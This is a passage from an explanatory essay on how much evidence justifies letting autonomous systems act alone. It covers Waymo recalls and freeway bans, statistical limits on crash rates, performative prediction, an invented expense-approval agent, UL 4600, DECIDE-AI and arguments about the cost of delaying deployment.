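Crash rates count harm that has already happened, whereas a recall or investigation can identify dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*) after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

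The problem returned, and in November California barred Waymo from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country. It also filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers 2026). That figure includes every vehicle running the software, whether or not it had shown the fault.

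One recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), so a comparison of injury rates wouldn't include them. The other recall came after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A person would remember the instruction, but a policy that relies too heavily on its current view might not.

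The same article describes two federal investigations that the crash rate can't replace. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. In the company's data, this adds one to a small number of pedestrian injuries (seven by June, against an expected 93). Investigators can also examine whether a careful driver would have slowed down sooner outside a school.

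The second investigation concerns whether a repair worked. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the known violations happened after the company said the update was in place. The fleet was growing and people may have started to watch for violations, so the count alone doesn't prove that the update made the cars worse. A fair comparison would use the number of violations per stopped school bus the cars met, before and after the update.

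### Old miles and new software

Waymo drove its 271.3 million miles with more than one version of its driving policy. Its mileage grew by about 50 million between the end of March and the end of June 2026, judging by the earlier total of more than 220 million in Quartz (2026). At that pace, a company would need more than a year to drive 250 million miles, and it will usually have updated its software several times by then. Adding up all the miles assumes that no update increased the rate of harm.

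Starting again after every update would be safer but would throw away relevant evidence, because most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. A compromise is to count each old mile as a fraction w of a new one. If neither version has caused a death, the 95 percent limit on the fatality rate is then roughly:

3 / (new miles + w × old miles)

Suppose an earlier version drove 300 million miles and the current one has driven 10 million.

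| Weight of an old mile | Upper limit, deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 30 |

The limit falls below the US rate of 1.2 only if an old mile counts for at least 0.8 of a new one (w ≥ 0.8). The formula doesn't determine w, so the company has to justify its value before seeing how the new version performs. A change to the steering policy should lower w much more than a change to the passenger's screen.

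A company might justify a high weight by replaying old trips and showing that the new version almost always makes the same decisions as the old one. This is another agreement rate, measured against the old software instead of a human. Suppose the two versions behave identically on 99.9 percent of trips, and an average trip is five miles. A million miles contain 200,000 trips, so the versions differ on 200 of them. In the worst case, all 200 end in a crash, whereas Waymo's injury-crash rate is below one per million miles. Even 99.9 percent agreement therefore doesn't justify applying the old version's safety record to the new one. The replay is useful for finding the 200 trips that engineers need to examine, preferably by letting the new version drive them in a reactive simulation.

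A new operating area causes a similar problem even if the software stays the same. Waymo's data show 100 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Over that distance, a fleet as safe as human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes and would have none about 15 percent of the time. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on Waymo's rate in Atlanta is 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The case that Waymo is safer than human drivers in Atlanta therefore depends on its record in other cities, and on whether Atlanta's roads and drivers resemble theirs.

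Freeways are a larger change because speeds are higher and closed lanes look different from closed streets. Before the November halt, Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets, so its excellent results there don't contradict the state's decision to ban its cars from freeways. The ban stays until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, 2026, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

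Suppose a fleet has driven 270 million miles on city streets and 5 million on freeways without a death, and its operator now wants to do a fifth of its driving on freeways. The upper limit on the death rate for freeways alone is 60 per 100 million miles. Freeway driving could therefore add up to 12 deaths per 100 million miles to the fleet's overall rate, which is ten times the national rate. Driving more miles on city streets would not lower the freeway limit.

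## Deciding how much autonomy the evidence supports

Agreement with logged human choices can justify letting an agent act without further tests if five conditions hold. An assessor can look for evidence of each condition separately and use any failure to decide which further test or limit to require.

### When agreement is enough

| Condition | Evidence for it | What to require if it fails |
|---|---|---|
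| The agent's decisions barely affect its later inputs | Cases arrive independently, and each needs one or a few decisions | Closed-loop tests over the full length of a run |
| The log covers the cases the agent will meet | Recent live cases resemble the logged ones, and each hazardous kind is common enough to score separately | Shadow running, and a rule that sends unfamiliar cases to a person |
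| The agent has the information the human used | A second person, given only the agent's inputs, reaches the same decisions | The missing input, or a person to make those decisions |
| Errors are cheap and reversible | Past errors show what each one cost and how soon someone noticed it | A person's approval before the action takes effect |
| The human standard is acceptable | Independent reviewers or later outcomes confirm the recorded decisions | A score against corrected decisions or real outcomes |

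A program that reads a fixed stack of X-rays fully meets the first condition but fails the fourth, because missing a tumour can cause serious harm that can't be undone, so a radiologist should still look at the images. A policy that steers a car fails the first condition no matter how well it scores.

Low-cost errors can justify giving an agent autonomy despite doubts about the other conditions. If a wrong decision costs at most £30 and someone checks the results after every 100 decisions, the agent can lose at most £3,000 between checks, however misleading its agreement rate was. But this limit holds only if the checks find the errors.

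The first condition can fail even when each case needs only one decision, because people may change what they do once they see how the agent decides.

### When people respond to the decisions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict. In its example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

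Some invented numbers show what happens when the bank keeps retraining its model. Suppose that 10 percent of a group of similar borrowers default at the basic interest rate, and that the bank raises the rate in line with its forecast:

default rate = 10% + 0.2 × forecast

A model trained on the old records forecasts that 10 percent of borrowers will default. The bank raises its interest rate in response, and 12 percent default. After retraining, the model forecasts 12 percent, and 12.4 percent default. After another round, it forecasts 12.4 percent, and 12.48 percent default. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 12.5 percent, which matches the default rate that results when the bank acts on it.

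Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. Let D(policy) stand for the cases and outcomes that arise when a given policy is in use. A policy is stable if no other candidate would fit those cases better:

loss of stable policy on D(stable policy) ≤ loss of any other policy on D(stable policy)

A stable policy can still be harmful. The bank's final forecast is exactly right, but defaults are a quarter more common than they were at the basic interest rate. If the bank had wrongly forecast no defaults, it would have charged no extra interest, and only 10 percent of borrowers would have defaulted. That forecast would even have had a lower average squared error, 0.100 against 0.109, because fewer borrowers would have defaulted.

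Retraining settles only if people respond weakly enough to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it reaches a single stable model when ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data move when the model changes, and γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the loss. The bank example meets this condition because 0.2 is below 1. With a value of 1 or more, the forecast would climb until it reached 100 percent.

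Some problems have no stable policy. If a model forecasts a jam on a road and every driver avoids that road, it stays clear. The retrained model then forecasts a clear road, everyone takes it, and it jams. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this case in which the model alternates between two wrong answers forever.

Later work shows that stability is easier to reach, but doesn't make it better evidence of safety. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods will reach stability, namely those whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, describes slowing down retraining to prevent large jumps. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding a stable model converge on the model with the highest loss in use.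 If a company reports that retraining no longer changes its model, an assessor still has to ask how much harm occurs while the model is in use.

### An invented case: approving expense claims

Suppose a company's staff decided 10,000 expense claims last year, approving 9,600 and rejecting 400. An agent agrees with them on 97 percent of the claims, while a rule that approved everything would agree on 96 percent. The agent would refuse 200 of the claims staff approved and approve 100 of those they rejected, so it would miss a quarter of the improper claims.

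The company lets the agent approve claims but not refuse them, and staff decide the rest. The 200 claims the agent would have wrongly refused are then only delayed briefly. For simplicity, we assume the agent's error rates are the same for claims of every size.

**Small refundable claims.** Of the 10,000 claims, 8,000 were for less than £50. The improper ones averaged £30, and the company can take the money back from the next month's pay. It costs £3 in staff time to check a claim. The agent would approve 7,600 of these claims, including 80 improper ones:

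checks saved = 7,600 × £3 = £22,800

wrong payments = 80 × £30 = £2,400

A second clerk who saw only the receipts and the company's rules made nearly the same decisions on a sample of claims, and an auditor found few mistakes in the original decisions. The agent can therefore approve these claims alone. Even if it approved all 320 improper small claims, the company would lose only £9,600, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact error rate.

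**Large payments.** Another 200 claims were for more than £5,000 and averaged £20,000. The money went to outside contractors, from whom the company could recover little. Staff rejected eight of these claims. At the same error rate, the agent would approve two of them, which would lose the company £40,000, while saving it about £5,700 in checks at £30 each.

An agent that caught all eight improper claims could still have a miss rate as high as 31 percent, the 95 percent upper limit for eight cases. To keep the expected loss below £5,700, it has to miss fewer than about 3.6 percent. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes more than 80 improper claims without a miss, which would take over ten years to collect. The company could speed this up by submitting fake improper claims, but these would test only the tricks the testers thought of. For now, the agent should recommend a decision and a person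 should approve each payment.

**Claimants who learn what gets through.** Staff used to notice when someone split a £90 dinner into two £45 claims. The agent judges each claim separately and approves both, and employees begin to tell each other. Suppose the agent approves seven improper small claims in the first month, and each one leads to r more the next month:

improper approvals this month = 7 + r × last month's

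If r is 0.5, the number settles at 14 a month. That costs £420 a month, well below the £1,900 the company saves on checks. If r is 1.2, the number rises to 15, then 25, and passes the break-even point of 63 in the sixth month. By the twelfth month it is 277, while the agent's agreement rate on last year's claims is still 97 percent.

Retraining could make this worse if the company adds the agent's approvals to the log as correct decisions, because the next version will learn that split dinners are acceptable. Staff should instead check a random 5 percent of approved claims, at a cost of about £1,140 a year. With r at 1.2, they would find roughly one improper claim every three months at first, and three or four a month by the sixth month.

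The agent can still approve small claims in this setting, but only with those random checks, a monthly limit on what each person can claim without review, and a rule that staff take over again after a set number of bad findings. It also needs to see each person's other recent claims, which staff used to spot split dinners.

### What published guidance demands

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for cars, trucks and other products that operate without human supervision. Its current edition, the third, dates from March 2023. The standard requires a *safety case*, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

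An agreement rate could support one claim in that argument, but the developer would also have to address the weaknesses of the evidence. UL (2023) covers biased training data and inaccurate simulation models. It allows no credit for a human who drives or monitors the vehicle, so a developer can't fill a gap in the argument by pointing to an alert supervisor.

A developer who limits where the agent operates must also account for situations outside those limits. In one of UL's examples, a developer excludes snow from the conditions in which a car may drive. The safety case must still cover snow that nobody forecast, perhaps by arguing that the car can stop in its lane and will rarely have to. Similarly, the expense agent's safety case must cover people who split claims to get around the £50 limit.

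The standard also applies after deployment. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that developers must attach measurements with thresholds to claims in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false, and the response can range from lowering speeds to grounding the fleet. Some of the measurements have to give early warning, because counting past incidents isn't enough. For the expense agent, one such measurement could be the share of expense claims just below £50, which would rise as people began to split larger ones.

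A measurement can stay within its threshold even when the claim it monitors is false. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose also checking for losses that occurred without earlier warning from the lower-level measurements.

UL 4600 doesn't specify how safe a product must be. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) said in its announcement that the first edition had no pass/fail criteria, and the third still doesn't specify how much risk society should accept. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes its requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient". According to ULSE, the standard's publisher, companies may use UL 4600 as guidance instead of seeking certification, and Waymo and the truck developer Aurora refer to it in their safety documents.

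*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, adds that the required independent assessor can work for the developer and the safety case can stay private. An outsider who knows only that a product conforms to UL 4600 therefore can't judge its safety case.

DECIDE-AI covers an earlier stage, the first small trials in which an AI system's advice affects patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, compare this stage to the early phases of drug testing, which come before large trials of whether a treatment works. The EQUATOR Network's register entry, *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, still lists the 2022 version.

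The checklist has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers have to report which version of the system they tested, any changes they made during the trial, how they looked for errors, and any harm to patients. They also report how often clinicians followed the system's advice and why they sometimes didn't. Clinicians' agreement with the advice differs from a match with old records, because the clinicians have seen the system's answer and can explain why they rejected it.

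DECIDE-AI covers what researchers report about a trial, not how well they design it. A team that didn't study how users learn to work with the system can satisfy the relevant item by saying so and giving a reason. Vasey and colleagues say that small trials usually can't settle whether a system is effective. The guideline is for systems that support clinicians, so a good DECIDE-AI report is not evidence that a system can replace them.

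Both documents require a developer to provide much more than agreement with past decisions, but neither gives a number that would settle the expense case. The company had to find its own by comparing the cost of wrong payments with the cost of checks. Full UL 4600 paperwork for £30 claims would probably cost more than the errors it prevented.

### The cost of waiting

Strict requirements can do harm too, because people go on dying in preventable crashes while developers collect evidence. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves use a model to estimate the number of deaths. In one scenario, cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90 percent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. Waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect cars saves 580,000. Early introduction saved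 more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios they examined.

The objection is even stronger if nobody can meet the requirements in advance. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) notes that proving safety by road testing before deployment would take decades or longer. Requiring such proof would therefore in effect ban deployment.

However, the model starts from a car known to be 10 percent safer, and RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to establish this. If a new car had an 80 percent chance of being 10 percent safer than human drivers and a 20 percent chance of being 50 percent more dangerous, replacing human drivers with it would raise expected deaths by 2 percent, at least at first. RAND also discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of the self-driving company Nuro at the time, and says that this did not influence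 the report.

A limited, reversible trial can avoid much of the loss caused by delay. If the new car drives only 1 percent of the miles, it adds a hundredth of the risk it would add by driving them all, while its developer finds out which kind of car it is. The expense company would save about £20,400 a year after subtracting wrong payments, so a three-month trial on a tenth of its small claims would postpone only about £4,600 of those savings.

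But a three-month trial on a tenth of the claims would miss the split dinners. Even with r at 1.2, it would include about five improper approvals, too few to distinguish growth from chance. The losses would not exceed the savings until the sixth month, after the company had extended the agent to everyone.

Small trials also cover too few miles to reveal much about deaths. Koopman and Widen (2024) made this point in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, when robotaxi companies claimed one to three million miles each. A car ten times as deadly as human drivers would have about a 70 percent chance of covering three million miles without a death.

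Koopman and Widen doubt that injury rates can fill this gap, partly because every car in a fleet runs the same software. A faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could affect hundreds of cars at once, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. A trial with ten cars may never include such an event, and even if it did, it would show little about how the event would affect a city.

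Any deaths a trial causes are also irreversible. Koopman and Widen object that early deployment can put today's road users at greater risk for the benefit of future ones. It can also shift risk between groups, and they quote another researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. A trial can measure such a shift if the harms are common enough, but it can't determine whether pedestrians should have to accept the added risk.

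Some of the benefit lost by waiting may also be available without autonomy. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical case in which automated cars have 10 percent fewer deaths than the average human-driven car, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking. The computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. Adding automatic emergency braking to human-driven cars would then save more lives than letting the computer drive, without the wait for a trial.
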